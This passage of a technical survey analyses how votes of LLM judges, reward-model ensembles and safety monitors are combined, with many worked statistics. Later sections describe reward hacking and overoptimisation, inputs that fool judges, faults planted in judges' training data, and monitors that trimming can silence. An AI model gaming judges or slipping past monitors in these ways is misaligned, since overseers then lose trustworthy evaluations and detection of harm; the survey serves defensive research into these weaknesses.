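A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be more accurate than its best judge. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three different prompts, as 21 judges of product data for an online shop. The judges read 12,726 product descriptions and decided whether each one supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver, contradicted it, or left it open. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so they were equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. But the majority vote was right on about 95% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one.

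Part of this lead may come from how Scarinci and colleagues set the correct labels. An expert decided only the 11.1% of cases in which the panel disagreed with the data generator's intended label. In the other 88.9%, the panel's answer was correct by definition. An audit of 400 of those cases implied an error rate of 2.4%. Correcting for that would lower the panel's accuracy to about 92.9%, while the best judge's accuracy could rise or fall depending on how it voted. The true lead could be much smaller than three points.

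The accuracy of a vote also depends on the quality of the judges. On SNLI the correlation was 0.354, almost the same as in the e-commerce panel, yet the vote was 6.5 points less accurate than the best judge. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) examined all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality. On hard questions, a trio's majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, combining three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

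### What mixing model families is worth

Developers often pick judges from different companies, hoping their errors will differ. Several measurements support this, but the effect is mostly small.

| Measurement | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
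| Scarinci and colleagues, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Scarinci and colleagues used only one model per family, so the largest gap, in the last row, compares different models with the same model under different prompts. It shows that adding a new model helps more than adding a new prompt. Three judges made from three models and one prompt reached 91.8% accuracy, while three made from one model and three prompts reached 89.9%.

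Kohli's panel contained only two pairs of judges from the same developer, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.603. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of independent votes to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for sets of seven judges. Trimming two judges would protect against any fault confined to one developer, since none supplied more than two, but the correlations suggest that many faults are shared across developers.

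Lower correlation between judges also helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on factual claims, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

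The formula for shared errors shows why. If two judges are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each error rate to 15% cuts that chance to 6.8%. A developer choosing between a more accurate judge and one less closely related to the others should often prefer the more accurate one, though the gain will be smaller if that judge also shares more of the panel's mistakes.

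### One common cause and the choice of α

Suppose nine judges are each wrong on 20% of items. Each item has a 0.39 probability of being affected by a common cause, which makes all nine judges wrong with probability 0.2 and all nine right otherwise. On the remaining items they err independently. The error correlation between any two judges is exactly 0.39, close to Kohli's figure. The table compares this model with full independence and with the beta-binomial model from the earlier nine-judge example, which has the same error rate and correlation but assumes that items vary in difficulty.

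| Number of judges wrong | Independent | Common cause | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 26.2% | 23.8% | 28.2% |
| Four or more | 8.6% | 13.0% | 21.3% |
| Five or more | 2.0% | 9.0% | 15.8% |
| All nine | 0.00005% | 7.8% | 1.9% |

The common cause makes a wrong majority more than four times as likely, but it slightly reduces the chance that three or more judges are wrong. Copying concentrates errors in a few complete failures instead of scattering them over many items.

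If a wrong judge counts as a corrupted one, trimming two of nine judges (α = 0.22) protects the result on items where at most two are wrong. Under the common cause, this leaves 23.8% of items unprotected, and trimming four (α = 0.44) leaves 9.0%. With independent errors, trimming four instead of two would have reduced the unprotected share from 26.2% to 2.0%. Under the common cause, no α can reduce it below 7.8%, because all nine judges are wrong on that share of items. When five to eight judges share an error, trimming can discard the accurate ones, as it did on the panel with a shared bias.

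A developer who knows only the average correlation cannot tell which column applies. Chen proves that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their average correlation predicted 2.1%.

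On Kohli's MNLI items, the common-cause model predicts about 127 complete failures, but there were only 51. A model in which items vary in difficulty fits that panel much better, as the earlier example showed, and under that model heavy trimming leaves even more items unprotected. It is safer to choose α by grading a sample of items by hand and counting how often more than two, three or four judges are wrong. If the count hardly falls as the threshold rises, a higher α mainly discards good judges on ordinary items.

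### Unanimity as evidence

When all nine judges submit the same report, the trimmed barycenter equals that report at every α and the trimmed variance is zero. This agreement is much weaker evidence when the judges' errors share a common cause. On yes-or-no questions, a unanimous panel of judges who each err 20% of the time would be wrong about four times in a million if their errors were independent. Under the common cause, it is wrong 16.5% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. A divided panel's majority is wrong only 2.3% of the time, because the division shows that the judges were not copying.

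Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in police identity parades. In their model, a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one parade in 100 is biased, and its witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt is 94% after three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only about 59% after ten do, because so much agreement is more likely in a biased parade. They point out that the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, acquitted defendants whom its judges unanimously condemned.

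Real panels are less extreme. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 9.1% of them, while the majority verdict was wrong on 36.9% of the rest. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, but if the judges had voted independently, only about 0.02% of them would have been wrong. In the e-commerce study, an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

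Agreement between repeated answers from one model can be even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers from older OpenAI models to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its usual answer was wrong in 48% of those. A judgment distribution built from repeated runs can therefore be narrow but far from the correct judgment.

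Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for some shared errors that needs no human labels. It gives each judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, and the check could prove an error rate of 2% to 11%. It misses all cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

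## Statistical models of the bias that judges share

Trimming and medians are applied to one item at a time, so they cannot distinguish a correct majority from one that shares a bias. Scores on many items contain more information. If several judges overrate long answers, their scores all rise with length, and a statistical model may be able to estimate this effect and remove it.

### Confident errors from assuming independence

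A weighted vote treats each judge's vote as separate evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead model the votes jointly. For a given true label, the probability of the votes J₁, …, Jₖ, each 0 or 1, is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢJᵢ + Σ WᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hᵢ determines how readily judge i votes 1, and Wᵢⱼ is positive if judges i and j tend to vote 1 together. Both can depend on the true label.

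In their example, judges 1 and 3 usually agree and the two labels are equally likely. The three judges vote 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives label 1 a probability of 96.8%. The correct probability is 3.8%, because this pattern of votes is about 25 times as common when the label is 0. This case is extreme, since the pattern appears on only one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the independence rule is right 83.8% of the time, and a rule that uses the correct probabilities is right 86.2% of the time.

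Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the independence rule can remain less accurate than the correct rule even with infinitely many judges, each better than random. Suppose half of all items deserve a "yes". On four-fifths of those, 95% of the judges vote yes, but on the rest a shared failure leaves only 5% voting yes. On items that deserve a "no", 30% vote yes. The independence rule treats a 5% yes vote as overwhelming evidence for "no", so it is wrong on 10% of all items, however large the panel. The correct rule answers "yes" in these cases because a 5% yes vote occurs only on items that deserve a "yes".

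The model was tested with six judges on the relevance of retrieved passages, the toxicity of comments and the accuracy of summaries. It learned its parameters from the votes alone. Its accuracy was 90%, 79% and 68% on the three tasks, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumes independence. A simpler version, in which the links between judges are the same for both labels, reached 88%, 77% and 64%. The best rule in that version is still a weighted vote, so much of the gain came from better weights and a better threshold.

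### How CARE separates quality from a confounder

An Ising model describes links between pairs of judges without saying what causes them. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the causes as hidden variables. One is the item's quality, and the others are confounders, such as length, that affect scores without being part of quality. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, assumes that all the variables are normally distributed and works in five steps:

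1. It collects the scores in a table with a row for each item and a column for each judge, and computes the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero in Θ means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
2. It splits Θ into S − L. The matrix S is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, and contains direct links between particular judges. The matrix L has low rank, which means that a few hidden variables can explain it.
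3. It finds the eigenvectors of L. Each one represents a hidden variable and gives every judge a loading, which measures how strongly that variable affects the judge's scores.
4. It takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as quality and treats the others as confounders.
5. It combines the judges' scores with weights based on their quality loadings. An optional correction subtracts the confounders' loadings from these weights.

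The split in the second step minimises

½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖⁎).

The first term keeps the split close to the data. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and penalising it pushes those entries to zero. ‖L‖⁎ is the sum of the singular values of L, and penalising it keeps the number of hidden variables small. The user sets γ and τ.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no labels. It divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them, multiplies scores from the three groups, and averages the products over all items. Under certain conditions, these averages determine the typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder, which covariances alone cannot do.

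The fourth step assumes that quality causes more of the shared variation than any confounder does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer can instead choose the factor that best matches human ratings on a small sample, or the one whose loadings are most even across competent judges.

In a test on FeedbackQA, a set of answers with human ratings, Zhao and colleagues combined ten language models, two human raters and two simple programs that responded to length or keywords. The program that responded to length had a loading of 0.74 on the second factor, which identified that factor as length, and a small Gemma model had 0.60. On the supposed quality factor, Mistral-7B had 0.80 but the two humans only 0.34 each. Noise in individual human ratings lowers their loadings, but the same pattern would appear if the factor partly measured preferences that the models share and people do not.

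### How much CARE gains

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets with panels of up to 20 models with at most 14 billion parameters each. The baselines included majority voting, averaging and two models that estimate each judge's reliability but include no confounders. The table shows mean absolute errors on the six datasets with numerical scores.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average | Best baseline | CARE-SVD |
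|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences, 0–100) | 31.15 | 33.66 | 29.07 | 27.63 |
| FeedbackQA | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.793 | 0.730 |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.608 | 2.274 | 2.274 | 1.957 |
| Summaries | 1.417 | 1.394 | 1.362 | 1.325 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.923 | 1.037 | 0.923 | 0.694 |

The paper reports that CARE reduces error by up to 26.8%, while a 2025 workshop version, *From Many Voices to One*, reported 25.15%. The 26.8% is relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, where averaging was already much better than voting. Compared with the best baseline on each dataset, CARE reduces error by 3% to 25%, or about 10% on average. UltraFeedback's reference scores come at least partly from GPT-4, so agreement with them could reflect a bias that GPT-4 shares with the judges.

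On the six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences, the better version of CARE beat every baseline on five, by 3 to 10 percentage points. On SHP, a set of human preferences between answers, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time and CARE-SVD only 54.3%, which was worse than every baseline.

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's finding that the best stable reweighting closed only 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Part of the reason may be that Kohli used strong models as judges, while the panels for CARE included some very weak ones. For example, Llama-3.2-1B had a quality loading of −0.01 on FeedbackQA, but a plain average gives it as much weight as any other judge. On FeedbackQA and the summaries, CARE kept only one factor, so its gains there came from weighting the judges, not from removing a confounder.

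Zhao and colleagues also used labels to tune CARE, choosing the penalty settings that worked best on a held-out 15% of each dataset. For a dataset of 5,000 items, that is 750 labelled items, which a developer could instead use to fit the judges' weights directly.

In a more direct test, GPT-4 added either a fake citation or emojis and decorative formatting to answers, and the judges scored both the original and altered versions from 1 to 10. The fake citation changed the panel's average score by 0.325 points on average, and CARE's result by 0.233. The decoration changed them by 0.506 and 0.375. CARE removed only about a quarter of the effect of these known biases, which fits Kohli's result better than the headline figure does.

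### Reliability learned from pairwise comparisons

Other methods estimate how much to trust each judge. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden strength s and predicts comparisons from differences in strength. In their version, BT-σ, judge i prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)/σᵢ)).

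A small σᵢ means the judge responds sharply to differences in strength. If one answer is stronger by 1, a judge with σᵢ = 0.5 prefers it with probability 88%, while a judge with σᵢ = 2 prefers it with probability 62%. The method fits the strengths and the σᵢ jointly to all the judges' stated probabilities, without human labels.

With eight small judges, BT-σ reached a rank correlation with human scores of 0.505 on summaries and 0.599 on dialogue, compared with 0.494 and 0.585 for the same model without σᵢ. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on summaries and 0.637 on dialogue. *AGORA* (2026), another method that weights judges by reliability, improved on a similar model by at most 0.014.

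The estimated reliability 1/σᵢ mostly reflects consistency. Qian and colleagues counted how often each judge preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. On summaries, 1/σᵢ had a correlation of 0.90 with how well a judge avoided such cycles and 0.72 with how well it agreed with people. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, so it can get a high reliability estimate.

Whether BT-σ favours a shared bias depends on how decisive the biased judges are. Suppose seven judges give the longer of two answers a 90% chance of being better, and two judges correctly give it 10%. Averaging gives 72%. BT-σ fits the seven exactly, estimates an infinite σᵢ for the two dissenters and gives 90%, effectively discarding them, as trimming did on the panel with a shared bias. If the seven had given 65%, averaging would still slightly favour the longer answer, but BT-σ would favour the shorter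 one, as the two more decisive judges do. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without ground truth, no method can distinguish a consistent biased majority from a correct minority.

### Why two score levels are easier than three

Some questions have an answer even when nobody knows how accurate the judges are. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, study how to rank several models by the average true score of their answers. With two levels, pass and fail, suppose a judge passes a share t of good answers and a share f of bad ones. A model that gives good answers a share g of the time then gets a pass rate of

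f + g(t − f).

If t is larger than f, this rate rises with g, so the judge ranks the models correctly even if t and f are unknown. The judge only has to do better than chance and have the same error rates for every model it grades.

With three levels, the same grades can support opposite rankings. In the example below, a judge grades two models, and the last two columns show the models' true mean scores under two assumptions about the judge's errors.

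| Model | Graded 1, 2 and 3 | True mean if the judge is always right | True mean if the judge marks half of all true 2s as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 10%, 40% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Vossler and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. With two levels, each model's grades correspond to a point on a line segment whose ends are the judge's typical grades for good and bad answers. The order of the points along the segment gives the ranking, wherever the ends are. With three levels, the points lie inside a triangle whose corners are unknown, and moving the corners can change the ranking.

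Adding judges does not remove this ambiguity if we know only how often each judge gives each score. Records of which judges agree on which items can help. The Dawid–Skene method uses these records, but it assumes that judges make errors independently, which is false when they share a bias.

A shared bias can also reverse the ranking of two models by pass rate. Suppose all the judges pass 80% of good answers, 30% of short bad answers and 50% of long bad answers. A concise model with 60% good answers then gets a pass rate of 60%, while a long-winded model with 50% good answers gets 65%.

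### Two models that predict the same scores

The most basic obstacle remains even with numerical scores and unlimited data. Suppose that in one world judge i reports q + eᵢ, where q is the item's quality and eᵢ is the judge's own error. In another world, judge i reports q + b + eᵢ, where the bias b varies between items but is the same for every judge. In both worlds, the variables are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

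| | No shared bias | Large shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality q | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Variance of shared bias b | 0 | 0.6 |
| Variance of each judge's own error | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between two judges' scores | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of a nine-judge average with quality | 0.96 | 0.56 |

The judges' scores have the same joint distribution in both worlds, because it depends on the first two variances only through their sum. Every rule that uses only these scores, including trimming, medians and BT-σ, therefore gives the same results in both. CARE would find a single factor and label it quality. Its proof that quality and confounders are separable assumes that their loadings across the judges are orthogonal, which rules out a confounder that affects every judge exactly as quality does.

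If some judges are more sensitive to length than others, we can detect the effect of length from the differences between their scores, but we cannot tell from those differences whether length is a bias or a sign of quality. Suppose judge i reports q + ℓᵢb + eᵢ, where q is quality, b is the effect of length, ℓᵢ is the judge's sensitivity to it, and eᵢ is error. If we redefine quality as q + b and reduce every ℓᵢ by 1, the scores stay the same. CARE avoids this ambiguity by assuming that quality and the confounders are independent, but longer answers may really be better on average.

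### Labels, planted errors and programs

Human labels on a sample can settle the question. Accurate labels on 30 items would easily distinguish the two worlds in the table, because the panel's average would correlate with the labels at about 0.96 in one and 0.56 in the other. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, where a confounder dominated the scores, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but it used a small labelled sample to identify which of its components represented quality.

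If a panel often splits into the same two groups, labelling items on which the groups disagree is an efficient way to choose between them. When one group is right on 80% of those items, most of the labels on a random sample of 15 will match its judgments 99.6% of the time. Some items on which all the judges agree must also be labelled, because disagreements cannot reveal an error that every judge makes.

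Human labels can also correct a panel's average. Prediction-powered inference takes the mean judge score over all items and adds the mean of human score minus judge score on a labelled sample. If a panel averages 4.0 on 10,000 answers but scores 100 labelled ones 0.6 too high on average, the corrected mean is 3.4. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correction has a standard error of 0.08. This corrects the mean but does not show which answers the panel overrated.

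Vossler and colleagues compared prediction-powered inference with averaging when ranking models on difficult science questions. Averaging's nominal 95% intervals contained only 56% of the true ranks. Prediction-powered inference, with labels on 5% of the questions, raised this to 89%, but its estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true one, compared with 0.92 for averaging. A small labelled sample can remove bias but add enough noise to make the ranking worse. Their own method uses no labels and widens the intervals to allow for unknown judge errors. Its intervals also contained 89% of the true ranks, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the true one.

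A developer can use items with known answers to test for a particular bias without human graders. For example, they can insert a false claim into a sound answer and check that the score falls, or add a fake citation and check that the score doesn't rise. These tests measure only the biases that the developer thinks to test.

Programs can check some properties, such as whether code passes its tests or a cited source exists. These checks are useful anchors because a persuasive answer cannot influence them. Programs that imitate a judge are less independent. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 programs that scored qualities such as readability and relevance, and one of them gave full marks if every name in the question reappeared in the answer. With eight of the programs added to the FeedbackQA panel, CARE's error was 15.2% lower than that of majority voting, compared with 11.2% lower in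 the main test, which used only language models. Zhao and colleagues chose the eight programs using labelled items.

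## Ensembles of reward models and monitors under optimisation and attack

Most of the panels described so far graded outputs that nobody had selected for high scores. But when developers use a panel's scores to improve a model, they select for high scores. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and software keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the judges overrate. When the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

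### Selection finds the errors that judges share

Acharya and colleagues corrupted scores at random in their tests of RoPoLL, so a corrupted majority arose only by chance. Selecting from many answers can make one likely. Suppose nine judges score answers from 0 to 10, and every answer deserves a 3. Each judge independently gives 5% of answers a 9 by mistake. Another 1% of answers contain a flaw that leads all nine judges to give a 9. The panel trims four reports, so its combined score is 9 if at least five judges are wrong and 3 otherwise. The table shows how often at least one of n answers gets a combined score of 9 because of independent mistakes, and how often because of the shared flaw.

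| Answers to choose from (n) | Five or more independent mistakes | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 47% |
| 256 | 0.8% | 92% |

On average, about 6% of the judges are wrong about a random answer, but all nine are wrong more than 90% of the time about the answer selected from 256. The corrupted fraction ε therefore depends on the output, and selection can raise it to 1. Trimming handles the judges' independent mistakes well but has no effect on the flaw they share.

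Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much selection can inflate the average score of a panel. If the judges' errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the selected answer's score exceeds its quality by at most

√(2v ln n)

on average, apart from any error that is the same for all the answers. Here v is the variance of the panel's average error, which equals one judge's error variance divided by the effective number of judges. Take nine judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.39, close to Kohli's figure. For n = 16, the bound is 1.59. Adding judges with the same correlation can never bring it below 1.47, whereas nine independent judges would have a bound of 0.78.

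An error that raises the scores of all answers to a question equally does not change which answer wins. Errors do harm when the judges share them and they vary between answers. The trimmed variance does not reveal these errors, just as it did not reveal the shared bias in the earlier panel.

Afrin and Shihab also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. For about 37% of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Choosing by the plain average score found a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 problems, compared with 10.8% for the minimum score and 7.5% for the best single judge. They tested five alternatives to averaging, not including trimming, and none was clearly better or worse. Across all possible panels, using five judges instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the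 rules might differ more with a stronger one.

### The reward-model ensembles of 2023

Early work on panels under optimisation used groups of reward models, called ensembles. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its preferences, and in some tests they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The five members started from the same pretrained language model, used the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

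They compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the five rewards. The next table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, and the trimmed barycenter to two invented sets of rewards.

| Five rewards | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised | One report trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 2 |

Taking the minimum, penalising variance and trimming all prevent one model's overly high score from raising the reward, as it would under the mean. With the minimum or the variance penalty, one very low score can sharply reduce the reward, whereas trimming discards that score too.

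When Coste and colleagues selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality eventually declined under the mean but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and they eliminated it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

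In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data and a test of factual consistency. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each language model. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

All the reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models produced these results in best-of-n selection:

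| Reward models used for selection | Selected summary beats the original model's |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. Ensembles also did better when judged by a language model that had not seen the preference data, but its judgements showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

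Eisenstein and colleagues also tested the median. The rules performed similarly, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse. The median, a robust rule, therefore had no clear advantage in this setting.

They also had to correct the reward models' zero points, which training on comparisons leaves arbitrary and which can differ from one prompt to the next. Otherwise, a median or trimmed barycenter could reject a model because of its zero point instead of its judgment. To do this, they added a term to the training objective that pulled the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

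Even pretraining the reward models separately did not prevent errors shared by every member of the ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text, while training for factual consistency produced short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully on outputs near their training data but can all make the same extrapolation errors on outputs far from it.

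### Later work on training against a panel

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are right on average, a model aligned with their mean approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√k, where k is the number of reward models. If they share a bias, the aligned model instead approaches the one that is best according to the biased mean.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using an evaluator's log-probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Because the average was of log-probabilities, a single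 evaluator could nearly have vetoed a wrong answer, as in the logarithmic pool. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far such errors spread between judges. A Qwen3-4B model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on its preferences. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The table shows how often this judge and two from other model families accepted its answers before and after the first round of training.

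| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| All three must accept | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

After training, the strict rule in the last row rejected more than a third of the right answers but accepted over half of the wrong ones. In 255 cases, all three judges accepted the new answer but had not all accepted the earlier one. In 117 of these cases, none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

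Using the strict rule as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou proves that if all the judges respond to the same surface plausibility, any rule under which an extra acceptance can only help an answer will accept a wrong answer that looks plausible enough. Trimming numerical scores does not always meet this condition. In the nine-judge example, raising the two corrupted judges' scores from 3.3 to 9 lowered the panel's mean. But the essential step of the proof only requires a rule to accept any answer that every judge accepts, and both trimming and medians do this.

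Changing how the judges checked answers helped much more than changing how Zhou combined the judges. The Qwen judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer without first committing to a solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own solution before comparing it with the answer. This method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and it made the smallest judge worse on programming tasks. Zhou also kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy was about 84% and the gap between judged and true accuracy was only 9 percentage points, because a model that is usually right gives few wrong answers for the judges to accept.

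Stronger judges may delay judge hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that weaker judges within a model family tended to be hacked faster.

### Safety judges under unfamiliar conditions

Researchers who test whether users can trick a model into harmful behaviour often rely on safety judges to decide which attempts succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. Many judges performed close to chance. Their averaged scores did not correlate clearly with human ratings either. On some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

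The judges' errors overlapped in a leave-one-out test. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges had misclassified.

These figures do not describe ordinary use, because another judge had already flagged every response in the data as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, so the sample contained many responses that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Some attacks create the same kind of sample by trying thousands of variations and counting a success if the judge flags even one response. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling went from the highest success rate to the lowest after a correction for false positives. Requiring several flagged responses per request made the results more reliable.

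### Misleading inputs and planted faults

Some inputs can mislead a judge even if no model has been trained against it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested near-empty answers that contained no solution. GPT-4o accepted one of them up to 35% of the time, and large open models from the Llama and Qwen families accepted a different one 60% to 90% of the time. Judges from different developers can therefore fail on the same simple input.

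Such inputs transfer to some judges much better than to others. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) collected misleading text for six general-purpose models and tested it on four specialised judges. One judge accepted at least one misleading text on 96% or more of the items in three of four datasets. Another stayed below 4% on all four, and the other two ranged from about 2% to 11%. This was a worst-case test in which the misleading text replaced the whole answer. When the text accompanied a wrong solution, average acceptance was 58% for the most vulnerable specialised judge and zero for two others.

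However, low transfer does not prove that a judge is safe. A different kind of input misled the most resistant judge on 32% of items in one dataset. Training a judge to reject known misleading inputs may help more. When an ordinary Qwen judge provided the reward, 5 of 10 training runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another ended with the judge accepting many wrong answers, but this happened in no runs with a judge trained this way.

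Someone may also plant a fault in a judge. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered judges' training data to make the judges favour one model. In the most severe case, that model's average grade rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on normal answers hardly changed, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the fault. When the attacker had much less control over the data, two of three versions of the fault did not raise the grade.

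Trimming works well if only one judge on a panel has such a fault. But Tong and colleagues used one altered dataset to plant the same fault in Mistral, Qwen and Llama judges, and all three gave grades of about 4.7 or higher. Judges from different model families may therefore share a fault if they learned to judge from the same public data. In the most severe case, averaging the faulty judge's parameters with those of a judge trained for a related task brought the grade back down to 1.6, even though the second judge was also faulty.

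To learn to exploit a judge's fault, a model also has to trigger it often enough during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model began to exploit a deliberate loophole in a judge at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 answers that used it. A model that produced such answers only 5 times in 76,800 samples never began to exploit it. Testing a judge on typical outputs may therefore miss a loophole that becomes important once training makes the outputs that use it more common.

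### Monitors and the most alarmed report

A monitor is a model that checks another AI system for bad behaviour, such as sending private data to an outsider. Most actions are harmless, and evidence of harm may be visible to only one monitor in a panel. Suppose eight monitors give an action a 2% chance of being harmful, while a ninth detects the private data and gives it 95%. The average is 12% and the maximum is 95%. Trimming the outlying report gives 2%, because it removes the only monitor that detected the data.

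For reward models, the most alarming report is the minimum reward, so the evidence on minimum rules applies here too. Minimum rules can stop an output that fools most of the panel, but they also reject more good outputs, which for monitors means more false alarms.

Suppose nine monitors each raise an alarm on 30% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, independently of the others, and that 100 in every million actions are harmful. Trimming two yes-or-no reports leaves an alarm only if at least three monitors raised one, and trimming four is the same as a majority vote.

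| Alarms needed | Harmful actions caught | False alarms per million actions |
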